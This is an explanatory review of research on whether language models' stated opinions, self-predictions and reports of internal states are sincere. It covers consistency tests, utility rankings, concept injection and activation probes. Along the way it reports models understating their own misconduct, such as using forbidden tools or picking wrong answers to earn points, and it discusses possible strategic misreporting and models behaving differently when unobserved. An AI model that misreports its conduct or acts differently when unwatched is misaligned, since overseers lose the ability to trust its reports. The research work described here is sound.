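Rewording the question, changing the audience and asking for longer answers all test what the model says about road charges in general. The tester also needs to check whether the model's opinion affects its other answers. She can ask it to advise an imaginary mayor, grade two candidates' transport plans or divide a city's budget, each in a new conversation.

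Gu and colleagues asked models 23 general questions about subjects such as morality, risk and fairness, followed by concrete versions of each. They measured the gap between how often a model endorsed a principle and how often it followed it in the concrete cases. If a model endorsed a principle 90% of the time and followed it 50% of the time, the gap would be 0.40. The average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

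These figures probably overstate the inconsistency. As with calibration error, chance alone produces a gap. A model that answered ten general and ten concrete questions by tossing a coin would average a gap of about 0.18. Some of the pairs also don't conflict. GPT-4.1 said it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then chose to swerve a car into one person to save five, but not into two. The researchers counted the refusal to hit two people as a deviation, although accepting one death to save five doesn't commit anyone to accepting two.

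In a more useful example, GPT-4.1 said that people choosing a partner put looks before money. Playing a man called Peter, it picked the better-looking of two candidates, but when the researchers changed Peter to Kate and the candidates to men, it picked the one who earned more. It said Kate would want a compatible partner and never mentioned gender, which was what the researchers had changed. A tester can use the same method to check a model's reasons for supporting road charges. If the model says the charges reduce pollution, she can describe a city where all the cars are electric and see whether its support falls.

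Taubenfeld and colleagues matched statements and choices more closely. They turned items from psychological questionnaires into statements about advice, such as "I recommend that a person should be future oriented", and wrote realistic requests for advice to test each statement. Human reviewers checked that one possible recommendation supported the statement and the other opposed it. The final set had 2,262 scenarios covering empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and the researchers sampled 20 replies to each from 25 models.

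All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Every human rater preferred to wait, but Grok 4's answer was to book the trip.

For the main comparison, the researchers used only scenarios that divided the human raters, so that an obviously right answer wouldn't hide a model's own tendency. How often a model recommends the impulsive action depends on how tempting the scenarios are, so 50% isn't a natural neutral point. But the self-ratings also failed to predict which models would be more impulsive than others, and the scenarios can't explain this failure because every model saw the same ones.

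Within individual models, stronger agreement with a statement sometimes went with *less* support for it in practice. This mainly shows that the self-ratings did little to predict behavior, and Taubenfeld and colleagues advise against reading it as a stable inverse relationship.

People sometimes act against values they sincerely hold, often because of temptation. Someone who believes in saving for retirement may still spend the money on a holiday. A model advising somebody else doesn't face that temptation, so weakness of will is a poor explanation when its advice keeps contradicting its stated values. Exceptions are a better explanation, since somebody who supports road charges may reasonably oppose them in a town with no buses. The tester should therefore choose cases to which the model's own reasons clearly apply.

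The direction of the gap between a model's statements and its choices helps identify the cause. Choices that fall on both sides of what the model stated suggest that it has no settled view. If its statements are consistently more admirable or popular than its choices, it may be trying to look good, though it could also sincerely hold a flattering picture of itself. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a gap of this kind. Models put more weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment in tasks designed to measure preferences than they did in strategic games.

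### Orderly preferences and their critics

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, came close to concluding that models have real preferences, whereas the results so far might suggest that they have none to report. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which outcome each model preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the results.

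They then tried to explain all of a model's choices by giving each outcome x a utility, a number that represents how much the model values it. Because choices vary between runs, each utility has an average μ and a spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x has an average of 1.0, y has 0.4 and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose x about 80% of the time.

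This worked better for more capable models. Their preferences also formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triplets, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. When these models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

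Mazeika and colleagues also had models choose between 150 policy proposals for the United States and compared the results with the simulated preferences of politicians. Most models had very similar political values, which the researchers saw as consistent with earlier reports that models lean left. An orderly ranking is some evidence that a model has political preferences, but it doesn't show whether the model supports road charges, which could rank near the top even if the model would oppose every proposal on the list.

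The method can also expose possible conflicts between a model's choices and its statements. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny favouring one country's population when asked directly. The denial could be insincere. However, the model was forced to choose between the options, and the findings of Mahajan and colleagues give reason to doubt that it would express such preferences if it could say that the options were equal.

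Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these preferences motivate models. They first reproduced the orderly rankings in seven models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and 92.1% of those between policy proposals. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese text, as competition entries. Zhou and Ackerman told the models that if an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high or low. Three other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

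| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first version, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome vs low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal for special effort vs no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" vs "You are skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome vs no stated outcome | 40.5% |

A direct appeal for effort improved the models' work, so they were capable of doing better. Offering them an outcome they had ranked highly made no detectable difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that orderly choices shouldn't count as evidence that preferences affect a model's behaviour in other contexts.

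That is a good reason not to treat the rankings as goals, but it is weaker evidence that the opinions are insincere. A translator who supports road charges may work just as carefully whoever gets the prize money, and people might reasonably want her to. Advice is a more relevant test, and Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did match their advice about donations. *Value Leakage* (2026) also reports that when a task led to a donation, models persisted for longer or shorter depending on who would receive it.

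Wang and colleagues had models carry out the tasks they chose instead of making only hypothetical choices. In their experiment with questions, more capable models again had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. When the researchers left out models with strong position biases, this trend held up reasonably well, but a similar trend for work tasks largely disappeared. The safest conclusion is that capable models have some stable preferences about what to do, but researchers can't assume that every opinion produced by a forced choice is stable.

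Numerical judgments may be less consistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a particular person would pay for various items. The difference between the prices of two items should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them, but no single set of utilities fitted the models' answers. These judgments were about somebody else's preferences, but a tester who asks a model to rate its support for road charges from 0 to 100 should still check the ratings against its choices before treating them as measurements.

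### Trained and staged opinions

The model might favour road charges in every test because its developer trained it to. Under the working definition, the opinion is still sincere if it now guides what the model says and does. People also get many of their opinions from parents and teachers, and can hold them sincerely.

Training can produce opinions that extend beyond the training examples. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly and found that its political bias also fell in new scenarios. This differs from training that changes only the answer to a direct question. Eriksson discusses an example from the philosopher Richard Moran, in which a student dutifully gives an examiner the lectures' account of what caused the American Civil War. If the student doubts that account, he needn't be trying to mislead the examiner, but he isn't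 reporting his own view either. A model that recites support for charges but ignores it when advising mayors is in much the same position.

A model could pass all five tests by performing an opinion consistently, for example if a developer trained it to favour road charges in every setting that testers are likely to try. If it also favoured charges in all other settings, the performance would be guiding its conduct, and the model would hold the opinion by the working definition. The worrying case is a model that stops favouring charges when the context suggests that nobody is checking.

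Testers can make such a performance harder by using choices that don't look like tests of opinion. Wang and colleagues argue that awareness of being tested is less of a threat to their results because most of their choices had no obvious "right" answer. A tester could offer the model a choice between editing a leaflet for road charges and editing one against them, then have it do the job it picks. A steady preference for the leaflet in favour would fit the stated opinion. A preference for the other wouldn't prove the opinion insincere, since the model might find more to correct in that leaflet. The tester would therefore need to swap the leaflets' style and quality too.

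## Testing what a model says it would do

The statement "I would keep to a correct answer if a user objected" is a model's forecast of its own behavior. A tester can check it by objecting to the model's correct answers and counting how often the model changes its answer.

Even if a model's behavior matched its forecast, that wouldn't show that it has self-knowledge. Someone who says "I get irritable when I'm hungry" will usually be right, because most people do. Similarly, a model trained on a lot of text about chat assistants can describe its own behavior fairly well by describing assistants in general.

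### Predicting a single answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two by testing whether a model predicts itself better than another model can. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 30,000 examples to predict properties of its own answers. For instance, given the incomplete sentence "Near the summits of Mount", Llama had to state the second character of what it would write next. If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". In other examples, it had to predict whether its next number would be even, or whether it would choose the option that brought more wealth. It had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

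They then trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same examples of Llama's behaviour. On new sets of prompts, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own answers better than Llama did, at 49.4% to 36.6%. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the first gap, because its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

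In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out what it would answer, then identifies the property it was asked about. That would explain why models failed to predict the length of a response or the sentiment of a film review they would write, since both depend on many words they haven't yet produced.

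Researchers disagree about whether to call this introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict itself better than another model does simply because the two differ in their training data or built-in tendencies. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that found models are better at predicting models similar to them, with no further advantage in predicting themselves.

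One of Binder and colleagues' negative results matters more for the statement about objections. They trained Llama and GPT-4o to predict whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, compared with 50% for always guessing the more common outcome. Both had learned something about when Llama changes its answer, but Llama predicted its own behavior no better than GPT-4o did.

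### Measuring a tendency and what the model says about it

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether a model could predict its tendencies rather than single answers. They measured how often the model did something in each of several conditions, asked it to predict those rates, and correlated its predictions with the measured rates.

Suppose a model abandons 10% of its correct answers in history, 30% in law and 50% in mathematics. If it predicts 0%, 20% and 40%, the correlation between its predictions and its behavior is a perfect 1, even though every prediction is 10 points too low. The researchers therefore recorded the average error separately. If the model predicts 0% for all three subjects, it hasn't ranked them, and the researchers scored the correlation as zero.

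Even a model with perfect self-knowledge wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates contain chance errors. With 20 questions per subject, a true rate of 30% has a standard error of about 10 points. If the true rates also vary by about 10 points between subjects, half of the variance in the measured rates is noise, and a perfect predictor's correlation with them would be only about 0.71. This limit is called the noise ceiling. Blandfort and Pawar estimated it for every combination of model and evaluation, and dropped those where it was below 0.71.

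A positive correlation still has to beat three comparisons before it counts as self-knowledge:

- **The same question about "capable AI agents in general".** If this predicts the model's behaviour equally well, the model may only be describing typical assistants.
- **Other models' answers about themselves.** If these predict the model as well as its own answers do, its answers aren't specific to it.
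- **Other models' measured behaviour.** This shows how much of the pattern is common to all models, without asking the tested model anything.

The last comparison also shows how much there is for a model to know about itself. If other models' average behaviour correlates at r with this model's behaviour, and the ceiling is c, the share of reliable variation specific to the model is roughly 1 − (r/c)². With r at 0.6 and c at 0.9, the share is 56%. It was only about 4% for accuracy on exam questions, because models find the same subjects hard, but about 97% in a test of whether an airline's customer-service agent would break company policy. A model's failure to predict itself is therefore informative on the airline test, but much less so on the exam, where almost none of the variation is specific to the model.

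### How the sycophancy test worked

One of the nine evaluations tests almost exactly the statement about objections. The model answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and a user then insists that a different option is correct. Each subject is a condition, and the rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons.

Blandfort and Pawar use Llama 3.3 70B as their example. When asked how often it would give way, the model predicted 0% for every subject. This prediction expresses the statement about objections as a number, and it was wrong. The model's estimate for a capable AI assistant, rather than itself, was also 0% in the condition they illustrate.

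They then gave Llama much more help by showing it the actual exam questions and the user's objections, and asked it to predict its response to each. Averaged by subject, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.20. The other models' average rates, which could be calculated without asking Llama anything, had a higher correlation of 0.37.

### The results across nine evaluations

The other evaluations covered exam accuracy, demographic bias, choosing wrong answers to earn points, lying under pressure (using MASK), using forbidden tools, breaking an airline's policy, handing customers over to a human, and extreme misconduct such as blackmail. The 12 model entries were six small or mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were each entered once with reasoning and once without. The researchers wrote down their main claims before scoring the final test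 conditions.

These are the average correlations with the tested model's behaviour:

| What the models saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The average behaviour of other models, at 0.53, beat every form of asking.

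The 0.04 is partly due to flat denials, which score zero because they don't rank the conditions. But answers to the exact items varied more, and asking about the model itself still gave no advantage over asking about AI agents in general (difference −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to +0.03). Any benefit is therefore probably small.

The 0.35 slightly overstates how well other models do, because averaging several answers cancels some of their individual errors. A fairer comparison uses one model's predictions at a time. Those predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with another model's.

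Predictions based on the exact items added a little to what other models' behaviour already predicted, mainly for sycophancy and demographic bias. That might reflect self-knowledge, or the model might just have used features of the questions that the other models' average didn't capture.

Giving models their own records didn't reveal any special self-knowledge either. When models were given their measured rates in some conditions and predicted the rest, the correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28.

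Frontier models didn't do detectably better than smaller ones. On the four evaluations suitable for comparison, their plain self-reports were better by 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which is too wide to rule out a modest improvement. When given the exact items, frontier models made slightly better predictions, but they predicted smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own.

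*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also gives self-reports limited support. The researchers recorded how 18 models carried out 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, and classified the models' habits in 23 categories, including when they asked the user questions. The models' self-reports matched their most common behaviour in about half of these categories. Some of this agreement may not involve self-knowledge, because the models' habits were often alike, and a model could be right about itself by describing what most models do.

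### Training a model on its own record

Training can improve a model's self-predictions, but it can also change the behaviour that the model is learning to predict. Suppose a model gives way to 40% of objections, and its developer trains it to say so. If the training also reduces that rate to 25%, the model's answer of 40% will be out of date. A second round of training could teach it to say 25% and change its behaviour again.

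Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on their own answers to yes-or-no questions. They measured how much more readily a model endorses a behaviour when that means saying "yes" rather than "no". Gemma's predictions of this tendency improved from a correlation of 0.76 to about 0.95, while its behaviour moved by only about 5 percentage points on average. Llama's behaviour moved by about 27 points, so its predictions partly described its behaviour before training. The gains were also narrow, with no consistent improvement on the sycophancy test.

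### Why the two studies disagree

*Looking Inward* and *Strangers to Themselves* mostly measure different abilities. *Looking Inward* tests how well a model predicts its own reply to a single prompt, after training on thousands of examples of such questions. *Strangers to Themselves* tests how well a model estimates how often it behaves in some way across many situations, usually without special training.

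Blandfort and Pawar tested this explanation using the same kind of training as Binder and colleagues. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting properties of single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its self-reported tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They hypothesize that the information needed to predict one response is already in the model as it processes the prompt, whereas a rate across hundreds of situations isn't represented in any single run. They didn't examine the models' internals.

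The two studies' results on giving way to users largely agree, since Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o even after training. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) offers a likely reason. Across eight model families, the kind of task explained far more of the variation in giving way than the family did. Models gave way more often when the user's claim was hard to check, and another model can also judge how hard a claim is to check.

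Asking a model how one specific change to a prompt would affect its answer may be more promising than asking about its general tendencies. In one case from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), 26 of 30 replies from Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of numbers a short program could produce. When the researchers renamed the program's "max" and "min" parameters "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 replies contained the error. Training models to predict how such edits would affect their own replies also improved their predictions for new kinds of prompt. The researchers don't assume that introspection explains the improvement.

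*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for self-knowledge. Models' explanations of their own behaviour helped outsiders predict it better than explanations from other model families did, even when the other models were stronger. This is evidence that not everything a model says about itself is generic. But explaining particular behaviour is different from forecasting how often it will occur, and the comparison with other families doesn't show whether a closely related model could explain the behaviour equally well.

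### How a false self-prediction can be sincere

Llama's prediction that it would never give way was false, but it could still have been sincere. If Llama really believes that it would never give way, that belief should also guide its other answers.

If a model wrongly puts the chance that it will give way when a user disputes a correct answer at 0%, a tester can use separate conversations to check whether it holds that view. She might ask whether a teacher who has just argued with the model should check its final answer against a textbook, or whether a company should use it where customers often dispute correct information. If the model consistently gives advice that assumes it won't give way, it probably holds the mistaken view. If it recommends extra checks because it tends to give way, its 0% forecast didn't reflect its view.

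Models describe themselves more favourably than they describe AI agents in general, which is the most suspicious pattern in the results. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for AI agents. The difference was 9 points when they saw the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models given only a description rated themselves 7 points higher than AI agents. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons.

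A model can be right to predict better behavior from itself than from AI agents in general. On the test that rewarded wrong answers, self-reports were 2 points too low on average, while predictions about AI agents in general were 31 points too high. But models usually understated their harmful conduct. On the forbidden-tools test, their self-reports were 42 points too low.

One possible explanation is that the models know their real rates and hide them. The researchers tested this with a survey method in which respondents say only *how many* behaviours on a list they would engage in. Comparing answers to lists with and without the embarrassing item gives an estimate for that item without anyone having to admit to it. Across six models, these estimates had an average correlation of 0.00 with the real rates. If the models had known their rates and only been embarrassed to admit them, the correlation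 should have been positive, although a model determined to hide its conduct could also have adjusted its counts.

Another explanation is that "would you" invites a statement of intention. Models often treated it as a question about policy and answered "I would not", or exactly 0%, but estimated a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. A model that answers "I would not" may sincerely intend not to do something and still do it.

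Models sometimes denied misconduct more strongly when the question described it more explicitly. One Gemini model's average prediction for choosing wrong answers to earn points fell from 75% to 0% with the more explicit wording. The model may have been trying to look good, but it might also have misunderstood the vaguer question or sincerely believed that it wouldn't do something so plainly wrong. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their experiments can't fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting.

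### Wording the question

When a tester can't show the model the exact test items, asking it to compare two situations works better than asking for a rate. For example, she can ask whether it would be more likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure if the question were about law or geography, rather than how often it would do so. She should repeat this for many pairs of subjects, swapping the order half the time, and rank the subjects by how often the model chose each one.

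In the evaluations where Blandfort and Pawar could use comparisons, these had an average correlation of 0.22 with behaviour. Direct self-reports averaged 0.04 across all nine evaluations. For sycophancy, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.03. Comparisons probably do better partly because the model doesn't have to admit to any particular rate. But they also don't reveal the rate, so a model could rank the subjects perfectly and still give way far more often than its users would accept.

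A tester who needs a rate will get a more accurate one by asking about capable AI agents in general than by asking the model about itself. When models saw only a description, their answers about agents in general were 7 points too low on average, compared with 19 for self-reports, and ranked the conditions better. Showing models the test items helps more. Once they could see the items, comparisons no longer had an advantage over asking for a prediction on each item. Explaining the test procedure without showing the items didn't help, and prompts that pushed models to admit to more misconduct made their rankings worse.

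The tester should also measure a few conditions herself, because some models rate themselves firmest on the subjects where they give way most. In development tests on sycophancy, using measured results to correct for this raised the correlation for comparisons based on the exact items from 0.23 to 0.35. If she can't test the model, its self-reports are likely to be a worse guide than measurements from a similar model.

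## Testing what a model says about its internal states

A model that finds a task interesting and one that merely imitates an interested person might write the same words, so counting a model's replies would not settle whether it is interested. Researchers therefore examine the model's internal states. They change a state and see whether the model describes it differently, or they measure the state and compare the measurement with what the model says.

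When a model says "I find this task interesting", it could mean that it is in a state that works somewhat like human interest, for instance by leading it to choose similar tasks again, or that it feels something. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) therefore places such statements between routine reports like "I'm uncertain about this claim" and outright claims to conscious experience. We can learn something about the functional state from experiments, but much less about feelings.

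### Four criteria for introspection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first released in 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic set out four criteria that a model's report about itself must meet to count as introspection:

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model says it knows something that it doesn't know |
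| Grounding | The state causes the description, so changing the state changes the description | A model correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, only because training taught it to say so |
| Internality | The state's influence doesn't pass through the model's earlier output | A model notices that its last few answers were strange and infers that someone has manipulated it |
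| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in the state before it says so | An experimenter makes a model more likely to say "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with that word |

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a looser definition of introspection, which requires only that a self-report be accurate and causally linked to the internal state it describes. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it can't do, and they concluded that it was imitating human writers. They also asked a Gemini model whether its sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was high or low. At a low setting it answered correctly, explaining that its recent replies had been consistent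 and focused. They count this as a minimal case of introspection. The answer fails Lindsey's internality criterion, because anyone who read those replies could have drawn the same conclusion.

Grounding is closely related to sincerity, because a sincere statement has to come from what the speaker believes. Suppose a model calls every task interesting because the assistants in its training data were always enthusiastic. It would say this whatever state it was in, so the report is ungrounded and may be a confabulation even if it happens to be true. The report can still be sincere, because the model might believe it and be mistaken about itself. In that case, its sincerity would not be evidence that it is interested.

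### How concept injection works

For each token, every layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to concepts. Concept injection adds such a pattern artificially, so the experimenter knows what the model ought to report. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about dust" and record its activations at one layer just before it answers. Subtract the average activations for many other words. The remainder is a pattern for the concept of dust.
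2. In a new conversation, explain that an experimenter may inject thoughts into the model's network. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
3. Add the dust pattern, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations at that layer while the model answers.
4. Ask the same question in other conversations without adding anything, and count the false alarms.

Lindsey did this with 50 randomly chosen words. A second model marked a reply as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and identified the concept correctly. Requiring the report to come first stops a model from succeeding by reading its own output.

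Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the model. None of the released Claude models in the experiment reported an injection in 100 runs without one. Some failures were odd. For example, after an injection of "ocean", one reply denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

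If a model misses most injected thoughts but rarely reports one that wasn't there, its reports are much more informative than its denials. Suppose a model receives an injection in half of its runs, reports 20% of them, and never reports one that didn't happen. After a report, the tester can be almost certain that a thought was injected, but a denial lowers the chance of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

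Lindsey also checked whether the injections simply made the model say yes more often. They didn't increase the number of "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

The results were much weaker when the prompt didn't explain thought injection. Opus 4.1 was asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" and answered yes in 42% of runs with an injection, compared with 20% without one. Its answers suggested that it had recognised the concept in only 2 of the 50 runs with an injection. Even in successful runs, the experiment verified only that the model had detected an injection and named the concept correctly. The model could have made up any further details, such as that the thought felt intense or out of place.

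### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Models are often better at detecting an injection than at identifying the injected concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) broadly reproduced Lindsey's results in Qwen and Llama models, with no false alarms in sets of 30 and 50 runs without an injection. But the models often detected an injection and guessed the wrong concept, frequently "apple".

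*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. The main model raised only 3 false alarms in 972 runs. At the best layer, it correctly reported the injected concept as something it had thought, rather than seen in the picture, 38% of the time. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, detected 61% of injections but named the right concept in only 3.3% of runs. Steering alone, the injection's ordinary tendency to make a model mention the concept, produced the right name more often (8.7%).

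*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injections but questions whether this is introspection. A model might react to an irregularity in its activations much as it reacts to a spelling mistake in a prompt, and report that something is odd without representing the oddity as a state of its own. It would then fail the metacognitive criterion.

A report can also match a state without depending on it, which is called causal bypassing. For example, a dull prompt might produce a state like boredom and, by a separate route, the words "I'm bored". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) relays an argument that detecting an injected concept is the strongest existing test against this, because a concept such as dust has no direct connection to the idea of having received an injection. This is a good reason to take detection seriously, but naming the concept is weaker evidence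 because the injection itself makes the right word more likely.

### How an internal change becomes a report

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a test that doesn't need a second model to judge the replies. They put ten labelled tokens in the prompt, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". They took the answer from the probabilities for the first token of the reply, so the model had no output of its own to use as evidence.

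| Model | Correct position when there was an injection | Correct "none" when there wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Choosing a position at random would be right 10% of the time. Accuracy fell below that level when the researchers injected random patterns of the same size as the concepts, so the models weren't just reacting to the size of the disturbance. However, Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in preliminary trials, which makes the results look better. The labels also affected the results. Llama reported an injection in 87% of runs with no injection when the researchers numbered the tokens in a shuffled order.

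They then looked for the parts of the model that produce the report, focusing on attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. They swapped the outputs of selected heads between injected and untouched runs and found sets of 32 "gate heads", about 3–4% of the total, that influenced whether the model reported any position. One or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it named. In one test, they took the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The model usually named the position injected in the router heads' run.

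This is good evidence that the reports are grounded and internal, because the researchers could change them by intervening between the injection and the answer. Resetting the gate heads to their untouched state suppressed reports even when the router heads still carried the location. A model can therefore wrongly answer "none" without lying, because it contains information about an internal change that didn't reach the part of the process that controls reporting.

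### Comparing the causes of a choice and a report

Injected concepts are artificial, so Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied preferences that a model had learned in training. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each with five hidden, randomly drawn weights for product features. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and very little about its price. The training examples showed only which product each character would choose.

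In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighed each feature, and compared its answers with the weights implied by its choices. The weights were random, so the model couldn't have guessed them from common sense. Early in training, the model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After three times as much training, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report its weights.

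They then tested whether the same parts of the model produced the choices and the reports. For each of 32 new characters, they trained one small add-on to the early version of the model and another to the later version. They estimated how much each component of an add-on contributed to the choices and to the reports, then scored how similar the two patterns were, with 1 meaning identical and 0 unrelated. The score averaged 0.34 for models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate models, the same layer contributed most to both tasks, while in the others, the choices depended most on a layer 11 steps later.

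The researchers found further support for this result by switching on only the components that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the add-on's effect.

This method is promising for statements like the one about interest because testers don't need to know whether the report is true. They would need to find a behaviour that interest should influence, such as choosing between tasks, and compare its internal causes with those of the statement. But the scores of accurate and inaccurate models overlapped, so the method can distinguish the groups but can't reliably classify an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through an unrelated process. All the accurate models were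 built on the later version of Qwen, so other effects of its longer training may explain some of the difference between the groups.

### Asking a model to rate its interest

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) came closer to testing the statement about interest itself. They studied four states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each state they built a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. For interest, they told the model to act bored in one set of answers and interested in another, then found the direction in its activations that best separated the two sets.

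The probes seemed to capture something real. When the researchers pushed a model's activations in opposite directions along a probe, a second model identified which of the two replies expressed more of the state with 63–97% accuracy, depending on the model and the state.

Each model then had 100 conversations of ten turns with a simulated user. After every turn, the researchers asked it to rate its state from 0 to 9, and left the question out of the rest of the conversation. They read the probe over the model's previous response, before the question, and again at the start of its answer to the question. With eight models and four states, there were 32 combinations to compare:

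| | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations in which higher probe readings significantly went with higher ratings | 13 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
| Average share of the rating's variance explained by the probe in those combinations | 2.0% | 13.6% |

These shares correspond to correlations of roughly 0.14 and 0.37. The results for interest were particularly discouraging. In two models, higher probe readings before the question were significantly correlated with lower interest ratings. Over the ten turns, the average interest rating rose while the average probe reading fell.

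Asking the question also changed the state. Martorell and Bianchi compared the probe reading after a rating question with the reading at the same point after the user's real next message. The median difference was 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous response had an equally large effect, so the change wasn't specific to questions about feelings.

Even the 13.6% may be too high. The model is already computing the rating at the start of its answer, so the probe may partly be measuring the rating rather than the state.

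### Why steering doesn't make the ratings reliable

Martorell and Bianchi also asked for ratings while steering the models, which means pushing their activations along a probe's direction without changing the conversation. The ratings moved as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, and the average effect ranged from 0.9 to 2.1 points across states. This supports grounding, since changing the state changed the report.

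But steering shows only that the state *can* affect the rating. Other things may affect it more in ordinary conversations, and the rating would then be a poor guide to the state. Similarly, a kitchen scale that reacts to draughts and heat will still move when someone presses on it, even though it doesn't measure weight reliably.

The ratings often tracked something other than the state they were supposed to measure. A state's rating was most strongly linked to its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, while picking one of the four probes at random would give 8 on average. A more sensitive analysis found that ratings were slightly more strongly linked to the correct probe than to the others. In Llama 8B, the wellbeing rating followed the interest probe far more closely than the wellbeing probe. The models' ratings of themselves were also nearly as closely related to their ratings of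 the user as to their ratings of "the assistant", another name for the model.

Larger models were somewhat better at distinguishing themselves from the user, but their ratings were no more specific to the state they were asked about. No model had more than 27 billion parameters. The researchers tried only one wording for each state and didn't let the models reason before answering. The probes may also measure the emotional tone of a reply rather than a state behind it. Still, a rating that doesn't even follow the tone of the model's last response is weak evidence of interest.

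Asking a model about its interest in a task can change that interest, so a tester should read the probe first and then ask the question in a copy of the conversation. She should also ask the model to rate its other states and other people's interest, to check whether its first rating is specific to its own interest. If the model says unprompted that a task is interesting, no question has affected its state, but she would need to compare such remarks with probe readings across many tasks, including tasks that drew no remark.

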